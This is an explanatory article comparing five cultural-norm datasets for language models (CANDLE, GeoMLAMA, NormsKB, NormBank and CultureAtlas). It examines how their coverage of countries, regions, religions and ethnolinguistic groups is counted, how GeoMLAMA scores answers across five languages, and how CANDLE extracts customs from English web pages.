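# How well cultural-norm datasets cover countries, regions, religions and ethnolinguistic groups: CANDLE, GeoMLAMA, NormsKB, NormBank and CultureAtlas compared

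## What the datasets test and how their coverage has been compared

A social or cultural norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group behave in a given situation, such as what a bride wears or whether a guest may refuse food. A cultural-norm dataset is a collection of statements or questions about the norms of particular countries, regions, religions or ethnic groups. Researchers use these datasets to test language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce words) on manners and customs, or to supply models with information they lack.

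Between 2022 and 2024, research groups in Germany and the United States published five cultural-norm datasets: CANDLE, GeoMLAMA, NormsKB, NormBank and CultureAtlas. The published figures for the places and groups they contain material about range from 5 to 193 countries and from 5 to 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups (peoples who share an ethnicity and a language). Whether these figures mean that some datasets are hundreds of times more inclusive than others depends on what each figure counts.

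### Red envelopes at Chinese New Year

*No Culture Left Behind* (Fung, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CultureAtlas, opens with the Chinese New Year custom of giving money in red envelopes, called *hongbao* in Mandarin and *lai see* in Cantonese. It uses this example because practices in Beijing and Shanghai differ from those in Hong Kong, Macau and the neighbouring province of Guangdong.

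Part of the difference is who receives an envelope. According to one CultureAtlas statement, married people in southern China typically give envelopes to the unmarried, most of whom are children. The World of Chinese's *hongbao economics* describes a similar custom in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, where an envelope can go to almost any unmarried acquaintance, while people in other regions give only to the elderly, close friends and relatives who have not yet started work.

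The sums differ too. *Guangdong sets healthy hongbao example* (Yuan, 2019) cites a survey with an average of 2,900 yuan per envelope in Beijing and 1,600 in Shanghai. *A Guangdong guide to festive giving wins hearts* (Zheng and Zheng, 2026) reports on a Guangdong chart that drew national discussion in 2026 and recommended 100 yuan for close blood relatives and 5 for neighbours. The exact ratio between these figures means little, because one source gives a survey average and the other a recommendation, and they are seven years apart. But even within the survey, the average in Beijing is nearly twice that in Shanghai, and the example groups the two cities together. There is also variation within provinces. In Guangxi, which borders Guangdong, Sixth Tone found that Long'an county was urging its residents to agree on maximum amounts before the holiday.

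If the finest label in a test is "China", the test allows only one correct answer to the question of who gives envelopes to whom. If someone from Beijing wrote the answer key, a model that describes Guangdong accurately is marked wrong. This is the argument for counting sub-national regions (states, provinces and cities) as well as countries.

### Probing datasets and knowledge bases

A probing dataset is a set of questions or incomplete sentences with known answers. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) is the clear example among the five. It uses sentences with a gap, for example one about the usual colour of the dress at a traditional wedding in a named country. The model ranks a fixed list of candidates (such as red, white, yellow, black and blue), and the answer key has red for China and white for the United States. Some gaps have more than one right answer. The staple food of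 Iran is both rice and bread, so a model whose top two choices are noodles and rice scores one out of two.

A knowledge base is a stored collection of statements. The usual unit is the assertion, one sentence that states a norm or custom of a named group, and the collection becomes a test only when someone turns the assertions into questions. CANDLE, NormsKB and NormBank are knowledge bases:

- CANDLE holds assertions from web pages, such as the one that tofu is a major ingredient in many East Asian cuisines. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, used it as an aid to a model and not as an examination. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from quiz websites and gave the language model GPT-3 matching assertions from CANDLE to read while it answered. The quiz did the testing.
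- NormsKB holds norms that Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NormSAGE*, drew from conversations with the help of GPT-3. They state that they do not separate levels of culture such as Cantonese and Chinese, which is exactly the separation that the red-envelope example calls for.
- NormBank pairs a behaviour and a setting with the conditions under which the behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, anticipate that others can convert it into standard tests. The conversion is easy to picture: hide the label and ask the model for it.

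CultureAtlas is both a knowledge base and a test. It contains sentences from Wikipedia, with 10,000 assertions reserved for a true-or-false test and the rest released for training. A language model generated the false statements. For the southern Chinese red-envelope rule, the false counterpart is that students in China give their teachers red envelopes with handwritten notes of thanks at the end of each term. Because this statement is about China as a whole, a model can reject it without knowing that the custom varies by region. Other false statements are about a specific region. One is that people in Macau believe sums containing the number four bring luck, when the usual custom is to avoid four because the word sounds like the word for death. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, classified this statement as true.

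Later papers use CultureAtlas as both a knowledge base and a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside CANDLE as a knowledge base. *CALM* (2026) uses it as a benchmark in experiments that sort its countries into high-, medium- and low-resource groups.

A gap in coverage has different consequences in a probing dataset and a knowledge base. If a country is missing from a probing dataset, no model gets a score for it. A knowledge base can include a country and still produce no question about it, because the test's builders choose which assertions to use. CultureAtlas's count of 2,557 groups covers the whole collection, so a group whose only assertion is in the training portion never appears in the test.

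### The comparison of February 2024

Fung, Zhao and colleagues set the five datasets side by side when they introduced CultureAtlas. Their figures are these, with the datasets in order of the number of countries:

| | GeoMLAMA | NormsKB | NormBank | CANDLE | CultureAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 5 | 5 | 160 | 176 | 193 |
| Local regions, state or province level | 0 | 12 | 102 | 298 | 1,089 |
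| Local regions, city level | 0 | 15 | 493 | 1,376 | 10,436 |
| Religions | 0 | 3 | 30 | 14 | 42 |
| Ethnolinguistic groups | 5 | 10 | 551 | 145 | 2,557 |
| Fine-grained norm framing | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Multilingual data source | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Fine-grained norm framing" means that the dataset records a norm's circumstances, such as age, gender, marital status or occupation, in separate fields. For the southern Chinese rule, "married" and "unmarried" would each be recorded separately. "Multilingual data source" concerns the raw material. CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia pages in English and on pages in a culture's main language that were translated into English. The "no" for NormsKB is hard to understand, because its conversations are in English and Chinese. GeoMLAMA also gets a "no", although its questions exist in five languages.

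Fung and colleagues, who built CultureAtlas, drew up this table to show that their dataset covers more than earlier ones, and two of them had also worked on NormsKB. This is normal practice in the field and no reason to distrust the numbers. A larger problem is that they do not explain how they counted the other four datasets. For CultureAtlas, they used a language model to identify details such as the country or ethnic group that each sentence mentions or implies. They do not say whether they did the same for the other datasets, searched them for names, or copied totals from the earlier papers.

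The figures appear to come from a mixture of sources. GeoMLAMA's 5 countries and CANDLE's 14 religions match the numbers their creators report. CANDLE's 176 countries do not, since Nguyen and colleagues worked from a list of 196. Their list of places contains no cities, so the 1,376 cities can only come from names in the sentences. These two counts most likely come from some analysis of the finished text, though this is an inference.

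### Reference lists for countries, regions and peoples

Nobody can count countries or peoples without a list of what qualifies as one, and each row of the table needs a different list.

The obvious list of countries is that of the United Nations, which has 193 member states. The CultureAtlas column gives the same number, although Fung and colleagues write only of "all countries worldwide" and name no list. Ziems and colleagues used a list of 195, which adds the two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine. CANDLE's 196 countries come from GeoNames, a public database of place names. "Every country in the world" can therefore mean three slightly different lists, and the choice affects how some places are counted. Hong Kong, for example, is not a UN member state, so its customs fall under China in a count by member states.

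CultureAtlas also relies on GeoNames for states, provinces and cities. This list is far longer than the list of United Nations members, because few territories are members, while GeoNames is designed to record places and has millions of entries. The levels can also overlap. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of a province, so a sentence about either could count towards the state-level row, the city-level row or both.

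Religions have no comparable standard list, so Fung and colleagues included every religious group or denomination with at least a million followers. This threshold does not settle how finely to divide religions. Christianity can be counted as one religion or as a few dozen denominations, and a dataset that names the denominations scores higher in this row than one that has only "Christians", even if it contains no more customs.

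The reference list for ethnolinguistic groups, the last of the numerical rows, is a list of languages: ISO 639-3, the international standard that gives each known language a three-letter code. BSI's *Codes for the representation of names of languages* defines its scope as a list that is as complete as possible and covers living, extinct, ancient and constructed languages. *Types of individual languages* defines an ancient language as one that died out more than about a thousand years ago. Such a language qualifies if it has a surviving literature or is well documented as the language of a real community. Hittite and Etruscan both qualify, and both appear among CultureAtlas's ethnolinguistic groups, where each counts the same as Igbo or Javanese.

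Language is also an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. Cantonese and Hakka have separate language codes, though speakers of both are Han Chinese. Most of the Hui, one of China's official minorities, speak Chinese and have no language code to distinguish them from the Han. This can matter a good deal for customs, since the Hui are largely Muslim.

The rows cannot be compared with one another because the reference lists differ so much in length. A count of 193 countries covers every UN member state, while CultureAtlas's 2,557 groups equal roughly a third of the more than 7,000 codes in ISO 639-3. The rows also do not show how much data a dataset has for each country, since a country with one assertion counts as much as a country with ten thousand.

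### Three meanings of "covers 160 countries"

The 160 countries of NormBank make a good case for taking the word "covers" apart, because three different facts could stand behind it.

*Designed coverage* is the set of places and groups that a dataset's makers set out to include. For NormBank this is 195 countries, because the people who wrote its norms chose conditions from drop-down menus, and Ziems and colleagues had filled the country menu with the full United Nations list. A country counts towards designed coverage even if nobody ever chose it from the menu.

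The *mention count* is the number of different places or groups named in the finished dataset. The 160 in the table is probably a mention count, since it matches neither the menu nor any total that Ziems and colleagues report. Mention counts can fall below the designed coverage, as here, or rise above it, as with CANDLE's cities. They are also easy to inflate, because a name can be ambiguous ("Georgia" is a country and an American state) and a sentence can name a place without describing a custom there. Nguyen and colleagues had this problem when they built CANDLE, and wrote rules to remove sentences about the American bison and the German Shepherd.

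*Annotator origin* is where the people who wrote or checked the norms come from. All of NormBank's annotators lived in the United States, so a NormBank norm about Cambodia came from someone in the United States who may have grown up in Cambodia or may only have read about it once. Broader coverage makes this problem worse, because the number of places grows faster than the supply of people who know them. Fung and colleagues, who built CultureAtlas, call it extremely hard to find competent annotators for so many regions and peoples, and note that crowdsourcing workers are mainly American or Western. The five judges who checked samples of their data were familiar with cultures in the United States, China, Korea and India.

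GeoMLAMA is the only dataset for which the three meanings of coverage give the same number. Yin and colleagues planned for five countries, their questions name those five, and they recruited annotators from each.

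## GeoMLAMA: the same questions about five countries in five languages

GeoMLAMA covers only five countries, but its design is the strictest of the five datasets. Yin and colleagues asked the same questions about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, and wrote every question in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. A researcher can therefore compare a model's answers about Iran in Persian with its answers about Iran in Swahili, which the other four datasets do not allow.

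### From 16 concepts to 3,125 prompts

To build GeoMLAMA, Yin and colleagues first chose 16 concepts that all five countries share but that differ in form between them, such as wedding dresses, units of measurement and the position of the driver's seat. They then wrote the gapped sentences as English templates, with a slot for the country. People who knew each country supplied the answers. Finally, the team translated the templates into the other four languages and added paraphrases.

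To check the answers, Yin and colleagues collected 33 survey responses and kept the answers that a majority chose. That is an average of six or seven people per country, so an answer for the whole of India could depend on about four people. That is probably enough to establish which side of the car the driver sits on, but much less reassuring for a custom that differs from state to state.

Each country has 25 questions, and each question has five wordings. This makes 125 prompts per country in each language, 625 per language and 3,125 in total. The wordings show whether a model's answer changes with the phrasing, but they add no new facts, so a country's score in one language depends on 25 facts, each worth four percentage points.

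### Scoring the colour of a wedding dress

Take the prompt about the usual colour of the dress at a traditional wedding in [X]. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each. For a candidate answer with *n* tokens, the first score is the average of their log probabilities:

*s*(answer, X) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(token 1) + … + log *p*(token *n*)]

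The average keeps long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens. The second step repeats the calculation with the country removed from the sentence and subtracts the result:

final score = *s*(answer, with X) − *s*(answer, without X)

An example with invented figures shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose a model gives "white" a probability of 0.45 when the sentence names no country and 0.30 when it names China, and gives "red" 0.05 and 0.20. "White" is still the more probable word for China, but its final score is log 0.30 − log 0.45 = −0.41, while the score for "red" is log 0.20 − log 0.05 = 1.39. The right answer, "red", therefore ranks first.

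The subtraction also has a drawback, because the score reflects only how much the country's name changes an answer's probability, regardless of how high that probability already was. If the word "American" raises the probability of white from 0.45 to 0.50, white scores only 0.11, while a colour that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 scores 0.69. A model that already expects American answers could therefore score lower on the questions about the United States.

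The final step is to compare the ranking with the gold answers, which are those the answer key accepts. Questions with several gold answers, such as the one about Iran's staple food, allow partial credit. The average question has 4.76 candidates and 1.20 gold answers, so random guessing would find about 25 per cent of them.

### What the 2022 models got right

Yin and colleagues' test scores are now only of historical interest. Across 11 multilingual models, most fell between 30 and 40 per cent, only 5 to 15 points better than guessing. Larger versions of a model did not reliably beat smaller ones. In an additional test, GPT-3, a much larger model, scored nearly 60 per cent in English and 0 per cent in Swahili.

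Iran was the only one of the five countries for which questions worked best in the country's main language. Questions about the United States worked better in one of the other languages than in English. This is the GeoMLAMA result that later researchers took up.

The ranking of languages for any one country could easily have changed with a different 25 questions. A score of about 35 per cent on 25 facts has a standard error of nearly ten points if models tend to get all five wordings of a question right or all five wrong. That is as wide as the range in which most of the models scored.

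### Reporting bias

Yin and colleagues attribute the language result to reporting bias, people's tendency not to write down what they expect every reader to know. Someone describing a Chinese wedding to Chinese readers has little reason to mention that the dress was red, but someone explaining Chinese weddings to foreigners will probably mention it, and may well be writing in English. A model trained on both texts would then be more likely to produce the fact when prompted in English.

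The GeoMLAMA paper looks for support for this explanation in Wikipedia by counting how often the relevant words occur together, and reports counts of 25, 7, 3 and 3. A few edited sentences could noticeably change the three smallest counts. Wikipedia also wasn't the main training source for every model tested. XLM-R, for example, was trained on a crawl of the web. The explanation is plausible, but these counts are too small to establish it. It also doesn't account for the result for Iran, because Persian speakers presumably omit the obvious as often as anyone else.

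*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity, reports a similar pattern. Prompts in English and in the local language did equally well on average, but English was better by 1.3 to 4.2 points for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan, and the local language was better for Spain, France and Germany. The paper proposes a related explanation, that English dominates detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and area studies. With only seven countries and such small gaps, this is weak evidence at best.

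### Separating the language from the country

A model might do badly on Indian customs in Hindi simply because it is bad at Hindi. The crossed design makes it possible to distinguish this from ignorance of India. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) reused GeoMLAMA in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* to test the chat models of the time, and published GPT-3.5's results for all 25 combinations of country and language. They marked an answer as correct if it contained at least one gold answer, which is more lenient than the original scoring.

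| Country in the question | In English | In Chinese | In Hindi | In Persian | In Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| China | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| India | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Iran | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Kenya | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

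Shen and colleagues concluded that English was usually the best language, and the raw scores support them. But GPT-3.5 did better than expected from the averages in four of the five cases where the language matched the country, even though English had the higher raw score for China and India. Questions in Chinese average 0.61, questions about China also average 0.61, and the whole table averages 0.55. If the effects of language and country simply added up, Chinese questions about China would score 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.55, or 0.67. The actual score is 0.75, eight points higher. The same calculation gives a gain of eight points for English and the United States, nine for Persian and Iran, and six for Hindi and India, but a shortfall of four for Swahili and Kenya. Eight points are only two questions out of 25, so the table alone is weak evidence that matching the language to the country helps.

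Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, made a similar separation with far more data, covering about 80 models and 13 languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Persian but not Swahili. They asked questions about local culture and general questions that require no local knowledge, each in both English and the local language. The gap on the general questions measures how much better a model is at English. Subtracting it from the gap on the cultural questions leaves the part that depends on access to cultural knowledge. English had the advantage on the general questions almost everywhere, but after the subtraction the local language had the advantage in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language. This result depends on the assumption that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original, but the pattern is so consistent that translation faults alone probably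 don't explain it.

Raw scores combine the two effects, which helps explain why studies of the same question disagree. *CulturALL* (2026) cites GeoMLAMA for the view that English does better, but this simplifies GeoMLAMA's result, since English was not the best language even for the United States. In CulturALL's own test, English prompts reached 36.40 per cent accuracy, 8.08 per cent lower than prompts in the native languages. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that the local language was better by 8.8 points for China and 15.7 for Indonesia, but worse by about one point for Iran. English did better in a study by Tonga and colleagues, in which GPT-4o generated statements about everyday life. Evaluators judged 81 per cent of the English statements about China culturally relevant, but only 59 per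 cent of the Chinese ones.

These researchers cite GeoMLAMA or ask its question, but they test models on other material. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) still lists it among the broad multi-region benchmarks. Few datasets ask about every country in every language, as GeoMLAMA does, probably because of the expense. Five countries and five languages make 25 combinations, while 50 of each would make 2,500. Ying and colleagues had seven of each. To save money and time, they paired each country with its own language and otherwise built only the combinations that involve English or the United States.

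*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. It compares four models' predictions of how acceptable people in a society find a behaviour with a survey of 90 societies. The models were asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages. They sometimes distinguished more sharply between countries in these languages than in English, but the additional differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models. Changing the language can therefore change a model's predictions about a country without making them more accurate.

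### Questions without a country

Yin and colleagues also removed the country from their prompts and checked which country's answers the models gave. Because the answers fitted India more than the United States, they concluded that the models had no built-in bias towards Western knowledge. There is reason for caution, because an answer can fit several countries at once. Red is a traditional wedding colour in both China and India, so part of the fit with India may be a fit with China. Readers also cannot check the results for mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, because the appendix table that should give them repeats the figures of another table.

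Newer models, by contrast, often give American answers when a question names no country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with 44 such questions, on topics such as emergency numbers and the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, although it would be correct for the relevant countries only 26 per cent of the time. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that 33.1 per cent of responses to prompts without a country were closest to the United States and 26.9 per cent to the United Kingdom.

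Eriksson and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closer to their own ratings for the United States than to those for any other country, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. However, the models' ratings for the United States were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey.

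Instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, probably explains part of the change since 2022. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found a stronger American bias afterwards. Most of the 2022 models had not gone through it.

### What five countries leave out

GeoMLAMA has only one answer key for each of its five countries, which together have about two-fifths of the world's population, and it does not divide them by region or religion. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested how well a national key works for India. They asked five people in each of five regions about everyday life and accepted a regional answer when at least four agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, but the answer was the same in every region for only 52 of them (39 per cent). Agreement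 was highest on traffic and lowest on festivals and rituals. A single answer for India is therefore fairly safe for GeoMLAMA's question about the driver's seat, but much less safe for its questions about ceremonies.

Hindi is the only Indian language in the dataset, although India has 22 official languages, a limitation that Yin and colleagues acknowledge. A low score in Hindi doesn't show how well a model would do in Tamil or Bengali. Pairing each country with a different language also rules out useful comparisons between countries that share one. Eriksson and colleagues made such a comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

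Because GeoMLAMA's questions must make sense in all five countries, the dataset cannot include customs that exist in only one of them, such as the red envelopes of Chinese New Year or Nowruz, the Iranian new year. Tonga and colleagues also object that GeoMLAMA treats culture as isolated facts. For example, it covers the colour of the wedding dress but not the order of events at the wedding.

The published comparison table nevertheless lists GeoMLAMA as covering five ethnolinguistic groups. Yin and colleagues recorded countries and languages but did not label any question with a people, so the five groups can only be the five languages relabelled. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) criticises this kind of substitution. Most Kenyans, for example, speak Swahili as a second language, after Kikuyu, Luo or another language of their own, and GeoMLAMA has no questions for the peoples who speak those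 first languages.

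## CANDLE: statements about 196 countries taken from English web pages

Nguyen and colleagues chose only the groups and broad topics for CANDLE in advance, and extracted the customs from English web pages. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, decided in advance which questions GeoMLAMA would include about every country. Extracting customs from the web produced about 1.1 million assertions, far more than annotators could have written, but it also means that the amount of material on a country depends on how much people write about it in English.

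Every assertion in CANDLE has a subject (the group it describes), a facet (the topic) and a sentence. Assertions about countries fall under five facets: food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. Nguyen and colleagues chose these facets with the help of Wikipedia's outline of culture.

### From eight billion sentences to 8,800 clusters

The raw material was C4, a cleaned crawl of the web with 365 million English articles. For countries and food, the six steps reduced it as follows:

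| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Raw material | 8 billion sentences |
| 1. Find sentences that name a country | 300 million sentences |
| 2. Keep general statements | 13 million sentences |
| 3. Keep statements about food | 769,000 sentences |
| 4. Group sentences with similar meanings | 42,000 clusters |
| 5. Extract key terms from the clusters | 12,400 key terms |
| 6. Rank the clusters and remove bad ones | 8,800 clusters |

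Step 1 searches for the names of 196 countries and their aliases, such as "the States" or "Colombians". Step 2 separates general statements from personal experiences and single events, so it keeps "Germans like their currywurst" and rejects "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". Nguyen and colleagues borrowed 27 rules about wording and grammar for Step 2 and relaxed some of them. For example, one original rule rejected sentences that begin with words like "the", which would have removed "The Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food".

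Step 3 uses an entailment classifier, a model that estimates how likely it is that one sentence follows from another. The classifier receives the web sentence together with the conclusion "This text is about food". CANDLE keeps the sentence if the probability is at least 0.5 and no unwanted topic, such as politics or business, scores above 0.3. It would therefore drop a sentence about Thai rice exports that scored 0.8 for food and 0.6 for business. With this method, nobody has to label training examples for each combination of group and topic, but the business filter could also remove useful norms, such as a rule about who pours the drinks at a business dinner.

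In step 4, software groups sentences with similar meanings, and GPT-3 writes a one-sentence summary of each cluster. *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge* (Nguyen, 2024), the doctoral thesis of CANDLE's first author, gives an example with five sentences about Chinese funerals. Four describe white as the colour of funerals, and one says guests are expected to wear sombre colours. The summary mentions only white. A regional custom could disappear in the same way if most sentences in its cluster describe what people do elsewhere. Fung and colleagues make this criticism of collections drawn from large, noisy sources, which they find mix cultural differences together and filter out important details.

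Step 5 selects words and short phrases that occur in more than 60 per cent of a cluster's sentences, such as "miso soup", so that people can browse by topic. Step 6 removes clusters without any key term, clusters from too few websites, and text that matches any of about 200 patterns, such as "the menu" and "the restaurant", which usually indicate advertising. The CANDLE paper reports 8,800 remaining clusters in its table but 8,400 in its text.

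CANDLE summarises only clusters with at least three sentences, so it loses customs that appear only once or twice in the crawl. This mostly affects countries that few people write about in English. CANDLE also limits each country to 500 clusters per facet, but the average country has only about 45 clusters on food, so this limit can affect only the best-documented countries.

### The interestingness score

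Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid statements like "Chinese food is good", which are common on the web and tell a reader nothing. They therefore gave each cluster a score, the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- *Frequency* is the size of the cluster compared with the others for the same subject and facet.
- *Distinctiveness* measures how rare the statement is among all subjects of the same kind.
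- *Specificity* is the proportion of nouns in the summary sentence.
- *Relevance* is the average probability that the entailment classifier gave the sentences for the facet.

Distinctiveness has the most interesting formula. Before rescaling, it is

log (sentences in all clusters ÷ sentences in clusters similar to this one)

where "all clusters" means, for example, all those about food in any country. The comparison hides the names of the countries, so "rice is a staple in Japan" and "rice is a staple in Laos" count as the same statement. Suppose the food clusters contain 200,000 sentences, of which 20,000 say that some country eats rice with most meals. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm to base 10 is 1. If only 20 sentences mention fermented shark in Iceland, the ratio is 10,000 and the logarithm is 4. The frequency score partly offsets this, since large clusters do better on it.

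Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference in distinctiveness between CANDLE and GPT-3 with five assertions from each about Chinese clothing. CANDLE's concern red wedding dresses, white at funerals, new clothes at New Year, opera costumes, and the ancient rule that only the emperor could wear yellow. GPT-3's include jeans, T-shirts and winter coats. Unlike CANDLE's examples, these describe what most people in China wear on most days.

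A norm can also be important because many countries share it. If people in thirty countries take off their shoes at the door, the rule gets a low distinctiveness score in all thirty, though a visitor to any of them needs to know it. A test built from the highest-scoring assertions would exaggerate the differences between countries.

The score mainly determines the order of the clusters, so its influence depends on how people use the collection. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023), in *GD-COMET*, used the score as a filter when training a model to infer the likely causes and effects of everyday events. To get highly distinctive assertions, they selected the 770,000 that scored above 0.5, which left out about 30 per cent of CANDLE. Students from five countries rated the model's statements as more culturally relevant than those of a version without CANDLE, but Bhatia and Shwartz warn that CANDLE may stereotype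 some cultures and underrepresent others.

### 386 subjects, of which 100 are occupations

CANDLE has 386 subjects, of which 272 are geographic, 100 are occupations such as firefighter and lawyer, and 14 are religions. The geographic subjects are 196 countries, plus continents, world regions such as the Middle East, and US states. Bhatia and Shwartz call all 386 subjects cultures.

The US states are the only subjects below the level of a country, so California has its own entry but Guangdong, with about three times as many people, does not. CANDLE includes a sentence about red envelopes in Guangdong only if it also mentions China, the Chinese or a larger region such as East Asia, and files it under that name. Ethnic groups are not subjects. CANDLE would treat a sentence about a Kurdish wedding in Turkey as a statement about Turkey, and would leave out a sentence that mentions only Kurds.

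The comparison that Fung and colleagues published gives a very different picture:

| | Subjects in CANDLE's design | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 196 | 176 |
| States and provinces | US states only | 298 |
| Cities | none | 1,376 |
| Religions | 14 | 14 |
| Ethnolinguistic groups | none | 145 |

Like the cities, the provinces and ethnolinguistic groups presumably come from names in the sentences, since CANDLE has no other field for them. A sentence such as "In the Indian city of Kolkata, Bengalis serve fish at weddings" would add a city and an ethnolinguistic group to the count, although CANDLE would file it under India. Someone who wants CANDLE's norms for Kolkata has to search the text for the name and may find only one sentence.

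The count of 145 groups may overstate coverage, because words like "German" and "Japanese" refer to both a nationality and a language. A program that looks for language names could count a statement about German beer as coverage of an ethnolinguistic group. The lower number of countries is harder to explain. Either 20 countries have no assertions in the finished collection, or the count missed their names, perhaps because it covered only part of the data.

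### How much CANDLE has on each country and topic

The CANDLE paper does not say how many assertions each country has. Countries average about 2,700 assertions each, and the 14 religions average about 15,600. Coverage also seems to vary widely between subjects. Fifteen of the 386 subjects had more than 50,000 sentences on a single facet, which Nguyen and colleagues cut to 50,000 before grouping them. The average country had about 3,900 sentences on food at that stage. The fifteen subjects may not all be countries, so these figures don't show how much countries differ. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics offers the whole collection for download under an open licence, so the assertions for each country can be counted directly.

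The division by topic is clearer. These are the figures for all 272 geographic subjects:

| Facet | Assertions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 240,459 | 35% |
| Traditions | 214,931 | 32% |
| Rituals | 116,839 | 17% |
| Drinks | 95,394 | 14% |
| Clothing | 14,170 | 2% |

Half of CANDLE's assertions about places are about food and drink, and many of these are not norms. For example, the statement that tofu is a major ingredient in East Asian cooking describes a cuisine rather than a rule people are expected to follow. CANDLE has a facet for behaviour, but only for occupations, so a rule about whether a guest in Iran may refuse food has to qualify as a statement about food, a ritual or a tradition.

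This may explain why CANDLE helped GPT-3 more with traditions than with behaviour in the quiz Nguyen and colleagues used to test it. GPT-3 answered 407 of the 500 questions correctly when given CANDLE's assertions, compared with 385 without them. Half of the improvement came from questions about traditions, where correct answers rose from 110 to 121 out of 152. On behaviour they rose only from 76 to 79 out of 125, although there was more room for improvement.

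### Quality tests on five countries and on 196

Nguyen and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the assertions. Three workers scored each assertion from 0 to 2 for plausibility (is it true?), commonality (have you heard it before?) and distinctiveness (does it set the culture apart?).

One test compared CANDLE with three earlier collections, using 100 random assertions from each. The assertions were about the United States, China, India, Germany and France, except that one collection covered only the United States and India. CANDLE's summary sentences scored 1.50 for plausibility, and its original web sentences scored 1.21. The collection written by crowdworkers scored 1.32, and the two that programs had extracted from online questions and similar sources scored 0.54 and 0.68. CANDLE's assertions are clearly more plausible than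 those in the two extracted collections, at least for these countries.

All five are large and widely written about. The test on all 196 countries instead compared CANDLE with statements that GPT-3 wrote on request. The two sets were about equally plausible, scoring 1.25 for CANDLE and 1.26 for GPT-3, but CANDLE's statements were more distinctive, scoring 0.89 against 0.73.

CANDLE's plausibility score was thus a quarter of a point lower on the 196 countries than on the five. The statements about less familiar countries may be worse, or the workers may have doubted customs they had never heard of. The samples also had different mixtures of topics, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The 500 assertions average two or three per country, which is too few to judge how reliable CANDLE is on a single country such as Laos.

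The workers' backgrounds make the results harder to interpret. Nguyen cites a 2010 survey in which most workers on the platform came from the United States and India. Those who did not know a custom could look it up online, which probably led many of them to the same kind of English pages that CANDLE uses. Distinctiveness is also difficult to judge without knowing about other countries, for example whether people in Nepal share a custom found in Bhutan. Agreement between workers was low, at 0.26 for plausibility and 0.25 for distinctiveness, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

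Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could identify 100 countries, each from five assertions with the country's name removed. It was right 75.4 per cent of the time with CANDLE's assertions and 58.2 per cent with assertions it had generated itself. On drinks in Vietnam, for instance, it identified the country from CANDLE's assertions, which mentioned snake wine and beer with ice cubes, but answered Germany when given its own, about relaxing drinks and popular beer. The test shows that CANDLE's top assertions are informative. However, some advantage was to be expected because the researchers had chosen them with a score that rewards distinctiveness, and crude stereotypes would also make a country easy to identify.

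### Descriptions by outsiders

People in India, Nigeria and Ireland use English in public life, so many of the pages about these countries are presumably by people who live there. For Laos or Paraguay, a larger share of the pages probably comes from travellers, expatriates and restaurants abroad. Nguyen acknowledges that the sources reflect what people believe, or "what the (English-speaking) Internet users say", and are not always true.

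Outsiders tend to write about what strikes them as unusual, and the interestingness score then ranks such statements higher. The filter for general statements in step 2 may add to the problem, because it removes personal stories ("my grandmother never let us…"), which people often use to describe their own customs. The sort of sentence a visitor writes, such as "The Vietnamese like to drink beer with ice cubes", passes easily.

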